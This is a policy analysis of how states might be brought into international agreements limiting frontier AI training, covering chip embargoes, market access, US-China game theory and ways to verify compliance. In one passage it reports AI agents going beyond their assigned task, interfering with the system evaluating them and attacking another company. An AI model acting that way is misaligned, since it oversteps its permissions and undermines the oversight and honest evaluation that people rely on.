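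States offered AI applications have some reason to be suspicious. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that the United States promote useful applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing power. A country that accepted might get good software sooner, but it would depend more on American suppliers.

Dennis and colleagues warn that a state that plans around promised benefits could end up more vulnerable than before if the supplier withdrew them. A supplier might also demand that the state use only its cloud service or stop developing competing models. Clare and colleagues point out that leading states may welcome this dependence because it gives them influence. That influence could also discourage cheating, but the supplier could use it in an unrelated trade dispute.

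Suppliers' policies can also change quickly. The Biden administration issued a rule that sorted every country into three groups for access to advanced chips and model files. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Trump administration signalled that it would repeal the rule before it was due to take effect in May 2025.

A treaty could make promises of access more reliable by allowing suppliers to cut off a member only if an independent panel found that it had broken the rules. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests moving in small, reversible steps and having states place in escrow valuable assets that they would lose if they broke their promises. These measures would make it harder for suppliers to respond quickly to a real breach, and a member that cheated with 10,000 chips could finish a banned training run before a panel had met.

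### What a Gulf investor would gain and give up

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) want to become major centres for AI. In May 2025 Saudi Arabia launched a state-owned company, Humain, to build data centres and develop Arabic models. Days later, the UAE and the United States announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of power.

Both countries can afford chips, so their main gain from an agreement would be reliable permission to buy them. CNAS advises the United States to keep developing data centres with both, with safeguards to ensure that neither overtakes it in computing power. A treaty that guaranteed supplies to members in good standing would be worth more to them than an arrangement the United States could change at will.

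The UAE would also have to give up training models at a scale it has already reached. In 2023, a government research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion adjustable numbers and learned from 3.5 trillion text fragments. Developers commonly estimate training compute as six operations per adjustable number per text fragment. By that estimate, training Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly four times the MIRI limit.

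A halt would also make Gulf data centres less valuable as investments. They could still earn money by running existing models, but they would lose customers that wanted to train large ones, and the MIRI draft would let the Executive Council cap the number of chips made each year. Chips for Peace would affect them much less, because they could continue to serve developers that met its safety standards.

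Gulf governments may join international agreements quickly when the terms suit them. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Qatar and Israel joined an American-led diplomatic framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. But neither had to accept a limit on AI training, so their joining is weak evidence that they would accept one.

### What India would gain and give up

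India wants both access to AI and independence in developing it. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for wider access to AI, especially in poorer countries. He also said India was building its own language model and offering start-ups and researchers affordable computing power. India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and made fairer access to AI resources one of its themes.

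More chips and research funding could help India keep its experts. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there. India could also ask for more than most countries, because American companies would have a strong interest in keeping it inside any agreement. Wiaterek and Snoeij describe it as the largest open market for the big technology companies and OpenAI's second-largest market.

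The MIRI limit is high enough to allow a modest Indian model. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²³ operations. But this is far above the level at which training needs approval, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to give that approval at the data centre, so either could refuse. India would be very unlikely to accept a Chinese veto over its national AI programme, because the two countries have a disputed border where soldiers from both sides died in a clash in 2020.

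India has also long rejected the NPT because it gives five countries rights that it denies to the rest. India would probably object in the same way to a council of the United States and China. A permanent seat might therefore matter more to India than extra chips, but it would give India a veto over the council's decisions.

### What a low-income country would gain and give up

Most low-income countries would give up little under the MIRI limit for now. In April 2025 Rwanda, one of the world's poorest countries, hosted an African AI summit in Kigali. The summit's declaration called for a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa and for investment in skills, data and computing power.

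Many people in low-income countries could not use AI access if it were offered. Dennis and colleagues report that only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. A ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, or $240 a year, which is at least a fifth of average annual income in a low-income country. Electricity, internet connections and affordable phones might be worth more to such a country than chips, and would do almost nothing to help it build frontier AI.

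Donors already provide some of these benefits as ordinary aid, which weakens them as inducements. To make them a reward for joining, donors would have to offer extra money or stop helping countries that stayed out. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting on basic digital infrastructure immediately, which makes sense as development policy but would leave less to offer in a later negotiation.

A poor country's bargaining power would depend partly on whether China had joined. O'Keefe warns that Chips for Peace might have to compete with Chinese technological aid that comes with fewer conditions. If China were a founding member, as in the MIRI draft, a poor country could no longer turn to it for a better offer. The poor country's membership would still matter to the other members, because a company or government trying to avoid the limits could otherwise put a data centre there.

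## Could chips and markets be withheld from states that stay out?

Nearly every advanced AI chip depends on companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If the governments of these places agreed, they could cut off supplies to any state that refused to join an agreement on frontier AI. A larger group of countries could also bar AI companies from their markets unless the companies met safety rules. The United States already restricts chip sales to stay ahead of China, but no government is known to have used either kind of pressure to make another state limit its AI development.

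### Where the leverage comes from

Nvidia and other American companies design most advanced AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. Scher and colleagues note that two or three companies dominate that market.

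*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, compares this supply chain with the nuclear one. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. This makes an embargo harder to undercut than the one in the ten-state example, because a country that broke it could usually supply only one part of what a chipmaker needs.

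The controls could also be narrow. Belfield cites an estimate that the best AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so governments could restrict them without restricting the chips used in phones and cars.

Buyers also have to keep buying chips, because chips need replacing and new generations are much better. Belfield therefore thinks a state would find it hard to stockpile them. But a state that lost its supply would still have its old chips and would fall behind only gradually, which might not worry a government that expected to finish a dangerous training run within months.

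Scher and colleagues are especially concerned that a country might join an agreement, build its own chip industry and then leave. Chip factories last much longer than chips, so members could guard against this risk by selling chips but not the machines for making them. Customers would then remain dependent on the same few suppliers.

### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Under Belfield's plan, an international AI agency would set safeguards for frontier AI and check whether governments enforced them. States in a Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. A country that later complied could regain access. The nuclear suppliers' 1992 rule similarly made sales depend on inspections.

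He would introduce the agreement in four phases:

1. Give every advanced chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. Make each holder responsible for its chips, and send auditors to check a random sample.
3. Build controls into new chips. A chip could prove roughly where it is by how quickly it answers a signal, or stop working without regular authorisation.
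4. Withhold chips from countries outside the agency.

Belfield expects governments that regulate frontier AI to support the agreement because they would not want a "compute haven", where companies could train models without rules and undercut everyone else. This is a good reason for a government that already has strict rules, but it would not persuade a supplier that wanted few rules, and the agreement needs nearly all of the main suppliers.

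Belfield accepts that the plan would encourage smuggling and efforts to make chips elsewhere, could look as unfair as the NPT, and might further antagonise China. He replies that American export controls already have these effects. That is true for China, but his agreement could extend the restrictions to friendly countries, and he expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent losing access.

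Countries would have to require safeguards such as risk assessments and security measures, but the agreement would not necessarily stop their companies from training larger models. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies could run the largest training projects together. The same export ban could support a stricter agreement, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce AI agreements, includes a rule that members would normally refuse to send chips outside the group.

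### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whether a country's regulation of civilian AI met common minimum standards. Members could then refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and to export chips and other AI inputs to them. The proposal draws on international bodies that oversee aviation and shipping and combat money laundering.

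In the stronger version, a country could be certified only if its own laws required these trade restrictions. That would discourage free-riding on the embargo, because a member that kept trading with outsiders would risk losing its own certificate and its trade with other members. Members could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together. This works only if the organization is willing to decertify a large member. If the United States ignored the restrictions, other members might tolerate this rather than lose American chips and models.

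National regulators would deal directly with AI companies, so foreign inspectors would see fewer secrets. A poorer country could ask the organization to monitor companies on its behalf. Trager and colleagues also suggest that a small group of countries could start the system and admit others later.

The import ban would be hard to apply. A customs officer can recognise a refrigerator that contains CFCs, but cannot tell whether an engineer designed a car part using a model from an uncertified country. Members could require importers to keep records, but this would add work for many companies with no connection to frontier AI. The ban would be more practical if it covered only AI services and products that openly include a model.

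Like Belfield's plan, this one is mainly about regulation. The minimum standards could include a training limit if members agreed on one. The proposal also leaves out military AI, so a state could be certified while its armed forces trained a model that the civilian rules prohibited.

### What Washington asks for in return for chips

The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 came closest to a worldwide system of conditional access to chips. It let close allies buy chips fairly freely and denied them to countries under an American arms embargo. Most other countries were each limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, but could get more by signing an agreement with Washington. Companies could also get more by meeting security standards. These conditions were meant to keep chips and model files away from China and to keep most large data centres in the United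 States and allied countries. They did not require any country to train smaller models or test them for safety.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It preferred to promote American exports, and in July Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support sales of complete packages of American chips, models and applications abroad. In November the department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to each of two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain, with security and reporting conditions.

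Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supplies needed for AI, began in December 2025. By June 2026 it had 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Critics call it non-binding and unfocused, and note that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Its organiser, US Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, presented it at the Hudson Institute as part of winning the AI race and making American-led systems the global default.

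On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other members signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They agreed that protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure was a shared task, and resolved to set up working groups. One of the five proposed groups would deal with "pro-innovation policy frameworks". The declaration sets no limit on AI development. Taiwan and the Netherlands did not sign it, and a chip embargo would depend on both.

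The Commerce Department released a new chip rule within a day of the declaration, and the rule took effect on 19 November. It was mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that sources regularly listed Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the ten largest importers of AI chips.

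The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the new requirements:

- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries.
- A data centre that already serves such customers has 90 days to get a licence.
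- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever the customer is, with an exception for American companies.
- A country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on its chip supply.

The threshold for renting is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed per chip assumed in the earlier 10,000-chip example, 750 chips would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 39 days. So the rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to compete with the largest American developers, but would not by itself enforce a limit that strict.

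| Proposal or measure | What it asks for | Does it limit AI development? |
|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | Regulation of frontier AI and international checks | Only if the safeguards include a limit |
| International AI Organization | Common standards and trade limits on uncertified countries | Only if the standards include a limit |
| Diffusion rule | Security, and limits on where chips go | No, though fewer chips would slow some countries |
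| American export packages | Purchase of American technology, often with security conditions | No |
| Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration | Protection of supply chains and infrastructure | No |
| November 2026 chip rule | Checks on customers, and licences for some buyers | It tries to slow companies from China and certain other countries |

The United States has shown that access to chips can influence other governments. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. An AI agreement would need this kind of information. But disclosure is a much smaller concession than a limit on training, and the minister may also have been responding to a scandal over chips reaching China.

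The same record gives governments reason to doubt that cooperation will secure their supply of chips. Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Israel all signed the San Francisco Declaration, but the new rule affected all three. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that shipments to Singapore and the Emirates now need licences, with some exceptions, and that chip designers headquartered in Israel may face immediate disruption because they cannot qualify for one of the rule's approved categories.

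American control over rented chips may also be legally weak. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing power, and had supported a bill to give it that authority. If a court rejected the new approach, states outside an agreement could again rent many of the chips they were not allowed to buy.

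### How long would the leverage last?

China is the country most likely to end the concentration of chip supply. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites an estimate that the production capacity of Chinese companies such as Huawei was 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2 per cent in 2027. The percentage could fall even if Chinese output grew, because Nvidia is expanding quickly. Chinese companies were making an older type of high-bandwidth memory and planned to ship a newer one by 2026.

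Even a small Chinese chip industry could weaken an embargo on small countries. For every million chips Nvidia makes, 2.2 per cent would be 22,000, more than twice the gift of 10,000 in the earlier example. China currently needs its chips at home, but it could supply a friendly holdout for political reasons. This would be less of a problem if China were a member.

China already seems less interested in the chips it is allowed to buy. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply chain, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He thought China was probably many years behind. As an official defending American controls, he has reason to say so, but if he is right, China is accepting a large short-term loss to escape American pressure.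 Other governments might do the same on a smaller scale if members of an agreement used chips to coerce them.

Openly released models also reduce the leverage, because a state cut off from chips can download a model someone else trained. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it. Estimates from 2024 and 2025 put the best open models between about three months and well over a year behind the best closed ones, depending on the measure. A government that mainly wanted useful AI might therefore accept being a year behind rather than join.

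Training methods are also becoming more efficient. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model takes 10,000 chips to train today, the number needed to train an equally capable one in the same time would fall as follows:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 100 chips are enough | Time until 16 chips are enough |
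|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 3 | 4.2 years | 5.9 years |
| By a factor of 10 | 2.0 years | 2.8 years |
| By a factor of 60 | 1.1 years | 1.6 years |

The MIRI draft would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100s undeclared. These calculations assume that past gains continue, which they may not, especially if an agreement restricted research into better methods. The disagreement over the rate matters because members would have several years to recruit holdouts at the slowest rate, but little more than a year at the fastest.

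As AI training became more efficient, a chip embargo would become less able to prevent dangerous training before it stopped working as pressure to join. Better methods help a state with 10,000 chips as much as a state with 100, so a government that wanted to compete commercially would still want more chips. But if 100 chips were enough to train a catastrophic system, limiting a state to 100 would not prevent it from training one.

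Barnett describes 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, including smuggling, training spread across many small clusters, and the release of a dangerous model. He thinks the spread of chips would be difficult to reverse, and advances in training methods almost impossible. He recommends that governments act early but gives no deadline, because nobody knows how capable a model will be before it is trained or how many untracked chips would be too many.

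He advises governments to keep chip production concentrated, sell chipmaking equipment only to countries likely to accept later inspections, and encourage smaller buyers to rent chips rather than own them. The San Francisco Declaration instead favours diversified supply chains. More factories in more member countries would protect supplies from Chinese pressure or a war over Taiwan, but an embargo would then depend on more governments to enforce it.

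### Making AI companies earn access to markets

Most countries cannot withhold chips because they do not make them, but they can decide who sells AI to their citizens. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr argue that middle powers, such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members, should use their combined markets to set conditions on AI developers. According to PYMNTS's summary of the proposal, *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), developers would have to let independent auditors examine their models and test them before release. The participating governments would share testing facilities and report incidents through a common system.

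More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency. An agency could write one set of tests for all these markets, so companies would not have to satisfy each country separately. But endorsing the idea does not commit a government to exclude a popular model that fails the tests. LaForge and Orr hope middle powers can agree on a joint agenda, including clear red lines for frontier AI, at a summit in Geneva in June 2027.

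Their proposal puts pressure on companies rather than states. An American developer could pass the tests and sell its models in India even if the United States never joined an agreement. The pressure would still be useful, and it might eventually change American policy, because a company that already follows the rules abroad has less reason to oppose them at home and may want its competitors to face them too. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because they cared about foreign trade.

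The EU's AI Act already applies to general-purpose models sold in Europe, wherever the developer is based. A company can comply everywhere, make a separate version for Europe, or stay out of the European market. In 2024 Meta withheld a new version of its Llama model from the EU because it considered European regulation unpredictable. Staying out would be much more expensive if India, Japan and Brazil had the same rules.

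Testing models before sale would not stop a company from training a dangerous one and using it only internally. Middle powers could demand audits of every model a developer trains, including those it never sells, but the auditors would need access to American and Chinese laboratories, which either government could refuse. Market access is therefore better suited to controlling what companies release than to enforcing a limit on training.

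The middle powers would also have trouble acting together. Each would prefer the others to insist on safety tests while its own companies got the newest models immediately. India, Japan and South Korea have signed the San Francisco Declaration, which favours rapid adoption of AI. A minimum participation clause would help, because no country would have to exclude a developer until enough large markets were ready to do the same.

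### Who would lose money, and who could retaliate?

Refusing chips to a poor country would hardly affect suppliers, but refusing them to a large buyer such as China would. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China, or 13 per cent of its revenue, even under American controls. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. TSMC is exposed as well, because 74 per cent of its revenue from making chips in 2025 came from its more advanced processes, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Much of that came from phone chips and other products that an AI embargo would not affect.

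Withholding chips from a country costs chipmakers less when demand elsewhere is strong. When Nvidia cannot make enough chips for all its customers, it can sell that country's share to someone else. The threat to withhold chips would be least credible during a slump, when chipmakers most needed the sales.

China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced export controls on foreign products containing even small amounts of its rare earths, which manufacturers need for chipmaking equipment, electric motors and weapons. Within weeks, the United States and China agreed to suspend some of their newest restrictions on each other. Most other holdouts could not retaliate on that scale, so withholding chips would work best on medium-sized countries without a powerful protector.

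Countries that shut American AI out of their markets would risk retaliation from the United States. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules harmed American technology companies. India and Brazil would find it hard to exclude American models while relying on American chips to run their own. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are less vulnerable because American companies need their machines, materials and memory chips, but all three depend on the United States for defence.

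Excluding models would also harm the countries that exclude them. Their companies would have to use older or less capable AI, and hospitals and programmers would complain if they lost a tool they relied on. This pressure on governments would grow as people became more dependent on AI. A threat to block the next model would therefore be easier to carry out than a threat to withdraw one that millions already used.

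### Fair treatment and trade law

States are more likely to accept restrictions that they helped to write and that apply to everyone. Chinese officials already object to American-led groups. After the San Francisco Declaration, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI (VOA, 2026). Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of blockading the AI supply chain. China would probably criticise any restriction that disadvantaged it, but countries such as Brazil could make a similar complaint about the November rule, which singled them out without giving them a vote.

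Trager and colleagues try to avoid this by giving seats on the organization's board to countries without frontier AI. Certification would also depend on a country's rules rather than its alliances. That would be fairer than a system run from Washington, although poorer countries might still need help to meet the standards.

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally prohibit bans on imports and exports and require members to treat each other's goods equally. The rules have exceptions for protecting health and for security, and members have argued for decades about how far these extend. China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO was not the place to discuss national security.

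An older dispute over shrimp is a closer precedent for certification. The United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges accepted the purpose of the ban but ruled that the United States had applied it unfairly, because it had insisted on essentially its own methods and had negotiated seriously with only some countries. The United States then accepted other methods that worked equally well and offered to negotiate with the countries it had left out. The judges upheld the revised ban in 2001.

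By that reasoning, an AI import ban would have the best chance if members followed the same standards themselves, gave every country a realistic way to qualify, and tried to negotiate before cutting off trade. A group that kept training ever larger models while banning products from countries that did the same would have a weak case. Many AI services also fall under separate WTO rules, where each country's obligations depend on which markets it has promised to open.

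A country that lost such a case might face few immediate consequences. The WTO has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A losing government can therefore usually prevent a final ruling by appealing. But a government that ignored trade law to enforce an AI agreement would find it harder to object when others broke that law to restrict its exports.

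## What would bring the United States, China and other military powers into an agreement?

Offers of chips and models would do little to bring in the United States, because American companies already lead in both. China would gain more, since American export controls keep the best chips from it. But China is building its own supply chain, and lifting the controls would shrink the lead that Washington wants to protect. Each government mainly needs assurance that the other is limiting its AI development too.

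In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) concludes that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also restrained. Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to chair a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering, argues that the United States could lose its advantage in a very important technology if American developers slowed down and Chinese ones did not. China would have every reason to abandon an agreement if it slowed down while American laboratories advanced in secret.

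### Beliefs that make restraint rational

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. Root (2026) is less hopeful in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, which models a race between the United States and China towards artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In the simplest version of the model, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. New weapons, repeated rounds and the chance to strike first worsen the rivalry. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds growing shared dangers, such as misuse or a loss of control.

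A small example shows how the answer depends on beliefs about risk. Suppose two rival states each choose whether to race or hold back. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so on average they gain nothing. If both hold back, each gets 0. A catastrophe would make each lose 100.

| Chance of catastrophe if one races / if both race | Payoff from racing alone | Payoff from holding back alone | Payoff if both race | Best choice |
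|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 8% | 5 | −15 | −8 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 15% / 20% | −5 | −25 | −20 | Do the same as the rival |
| 30% / 45% | −20 | −40 | −45 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

When the risks are lowest, the two rivals face the same trap as the states in the ten-state example. Both race and lose 8, although both would prefer mutual restraint, so they need a treaty with penalties. When the risks are highest, each would stop even if the other did not.

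When the risks are in the middle range, a state wants to hold back if its rival does and to race if its rival races. It expects to do better by holding back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Inspections would raise that confidence, so they could bring both states into an agreement without any other reward.

A lead affects a government's decision most when the government thinks the danger is small. At the lowest risk level, a state that put its chance of winning above 90 per cent would rather race than have both sides stop, so even perfect inspections would not persuade it to join. At the middle and highest levels, even a state certain to win would prefer mutual restraint. Governments may also disagree about how large the lead is. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that American models are about seven months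 ahead of China's.

### The case against limits

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that if the United States accepted limits, other countries would use the time to catch up with it or overtake it. They expect governments to break their promises whenever their security or prosperity is threatened. Checking compliance would require deep access to models, data and code, which they think states and companies would refuse. They consider nuclear weapons easier to monitor because these need components that are scarce, expensive or hard to move.

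They also think AI is unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. Anyone who shares their beliefs that the risk is low, a lead is valuable and violations are hard to detect has good reason to oppose a treaty. But that reasoning depends heavily on the belief about risk. If a secret project could destroy the country running it, that country has some reason not to start one, even if nobody would catch it.

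The evidence on risk has also changed since they wrote in January 2025. Wagman points to an incident in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them, attacking the AI company Hugging Face in the process. The incident makes it harder to treat loss of control as purely hypothetical, though it does not show that AI will cause a catastrophe.

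The United States could lose its lead under a limit even if nobody cheated. If the members set a training limit that American developers had already passed, Chinese developers could legally catch up to that limit. Models would also keep improving under a fixed limit, as Finke notes, so the country that found better data and methods faster would move ahead.

China might have the opposite complaint, that a limit would keep it in second place. It has consistently rejected three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A limit set above anything either country had trained would avoid this dispute, but it would not restrain anyone at first.

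Some researchers think the United States could manage without a treaty. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that it could control frontier AI through domestic law, at least in the short term, if it kept its lead through strong export controls and prevented the theft of its models. A seven-month lead would not give it much time. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would make the American AI industry more resilient and prepare the country to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it. That could make war less likely, but it would do less about an accident with a model built in the United States.

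### Why arms control is rare

A state may refuse to join an arms agreement because of inspections, even though they can give each side confidence in the other. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman study this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Two rivals could often save money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, yet such agreements have been very rare.

Their explanation is that inspectors must see enough to be sure a state is complying, but what they see may also reveal to its enemies where its most important sites are, how good its weapons are or where it is weak. If a rival could use this knowledge to win a war, the inspected state would be safer without the agreement. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection reassures the other side without exposing too much, and for many weapons there may be no such level.

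Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the arms races between the world wars and in the Cold War. Iraq had to admit inspectors to sensitive military sites while the United States was openly hostile to its government. American newspapers later reported that US intelligence had used the inspection mission to spy on Iraq. The Soviet Union, which had long resisted inspections on its territory, accepted in the 1970s limits on missile launchers that each side could check with satellites, which could count silos without revealing how the missiles worked.

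Countries could find it hard to accept inspections of frontier AI, because inspectors might learn trade secrets, military capabilities or, as Iran says of its nuclear sites, where to aim an attack. But inspectors could count chips, as they can count missile silos, without learning much about what the chips do. So whether the United States and China could accept inspections depends partly on how much inspectors can learn from the chips alone.

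### What inspectors could check

Scher and Thiergart consider a case in which the United States and China check each other's compliance and both governments are willing to spend heavily on cheating. They examine how to locate AI chips, how to confirm that known chips are not training a large model, and how to ensure that a state submits its real model for testing.

| Method | What it would reveal | How ready it was in November 2024 |
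|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Where chips are and how many there are | Usable at once if states admit inspectors |
| Chips report where they are | Possibly only a rough location | Needs chips that resist tampering |
| Inspectors rerun part of a declared job | The code and data, unless the site keeps them secret | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Slow links isolate small groups of chips | Little about the work | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
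| A secure processor supervises each chip | Potentially only whether the chip obeys the rules | Engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years |
| Testers run a model in a sealed part of a chip | Test results, without the model itself | Simple versions expected soon, but states might break into them |

The verification methods that reveal the least generally need the most new technology. Scher and Thiergart think governments could make up for missing technology by letting inspectors into more places, but Coe and Vaynman expect rivals to resist that access.

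Slowing the links between chips is a partial exception. Inspectors might let 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but very slowly with anything outside the group. As with the slow cables for donated chips, this would hinder training far more than running finished models. Inspectors would need to enter the building and watch the cables but would not need to see any code.

Inspectors could also ask a data centre to account for its chips' time. The operator would declare each job, inspectors would check some of the declarations, and the operator would have to show that too little time was left over for a banned training run. How much it must account for depends on the limit. Suppose that inspectors review a site with 100,000 chips every 90 days, and the chips work at the speed assumed in the earlier example of a gift of 10,000:

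| Training limit | Time to reach it | Share of chip time the operator must account for |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the MIRI draft | 7 hours | More than 99.6% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.9 days | About 97% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | About 68% |

A strict limit would need far more intrusive inspections than a loose one. A government that wanted to stop AI progress entirely would have to persuade its rival to reveal nearly all the computing done in the rival's largest data centres.

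The example also assumes that inspectors know about every large site. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings, because developers may learn to train one model across many small sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips. They expect most of their methods to need years of research, but think governments with enough political will could verify many agreements sooner. Whistleblowers and interviews with staff could help immediately, but might work less well in a country where informing on the government is especially dangerous.

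A government also has to know what its own companies are doing before it can prove to a rival that it is complying. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states that first decide how closely to supervise their AI industries, then repeatedly choose whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. Even if both prefer restraint, they can end up racing if one doubts that the other will make its industry transparent.

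In this model, whether restraint is possible depends on the state with more to lose from transparency. RAND therefore suggests that a country might help its rival build chip registries or give it access to shared monitoring equipment. This would be an unusual inducement because it would also benefit the state offering it. For example, the United States might pay for equipment that let China prove its compliance without exposing its secrets.

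### What the first state to break the agreement would gain

Even good inspections may fail to reassure a state if its rival could gain a decisive advantage before anyone responded. The secure processors that Scher and Thiergart describe could reduce this danger. Onni Aarne and James Petrie describe two designs in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). In one, the processors only prove what the chips are doing. In the other, they automatically enforce the members' rules, which members can change by sending the chips signed instructions.

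The two designs would give the first defector different advantages:

| Design | What a state must do to break the limit | What its rival can do |
|---|---|---|
| Processors report on the chips | Stop reporting and start training | Restart its own training as soon as it notices |
| Processors enforce the rules | Defeat the processors, or build or hide other chips | Little at first, unless the rules release its chips too |

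If the processors only report how they are used, a state can leave the agreement quickly, but its advantage lasts only until its rival restarts development. If the processors enforce the limit, leaving is much harder, but a state that secretly learned to bypass the controls could race ahead while its compliant rival's chips were still locked. Members could reduce this advantage by agreeing to unlock everyone's chips if a breach is proven. But unlocking them would restart the race, and a state that wanted to escape the limit might fabricate a breach.

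Members could go further and give each state a digital key that the others' chips need to keep working, so any member could halt the rest. Finke considers this more favourable than an ordinary treaty but does not assume it will be available. A government would have to trust its rival a great deal to accept this arrangement, because a member that withheld its key during a war or trade dispute could shut down other countries' hospital software as well as their AI training.

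Members could also threaten penalties for defection. David Manheim, who works on catastrophic risks, proposes making them larger than the defector's gain. In the low-risk version of the two-state example, a state that races alone gains 5. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty would have to exceed 10. No outside authority could impose such a penalty on the United States or China, so the main deterrent for each would have to be the other's threat to race too.

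That threat weakens as AGI approaches. Suppose the payoffs in the low-risk example are yearly and catching a cheat takes a year. The cheat gains 5 in the first year and loses 8 in every later year, once both states are racing. Cheating is therefore a net loss if AGI is several years away, but a net gain for a state that expects to have AGI within a year.

RAND's model leads to the same conclusion about timing. Fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, but not by a state that thinks it can reach AGI first without much danger. Once rivals believe AGI is close, the only remaining deterrent may be consequences that follow its arrival, and RAND recommends designing these in advance. Effective ones would be hard to find, because if AGI made a state far more powerful than its rivals, it could ignore promises about what would happen next, and the other members might be unable to enforce them.

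### Leaving, relaxing and braking

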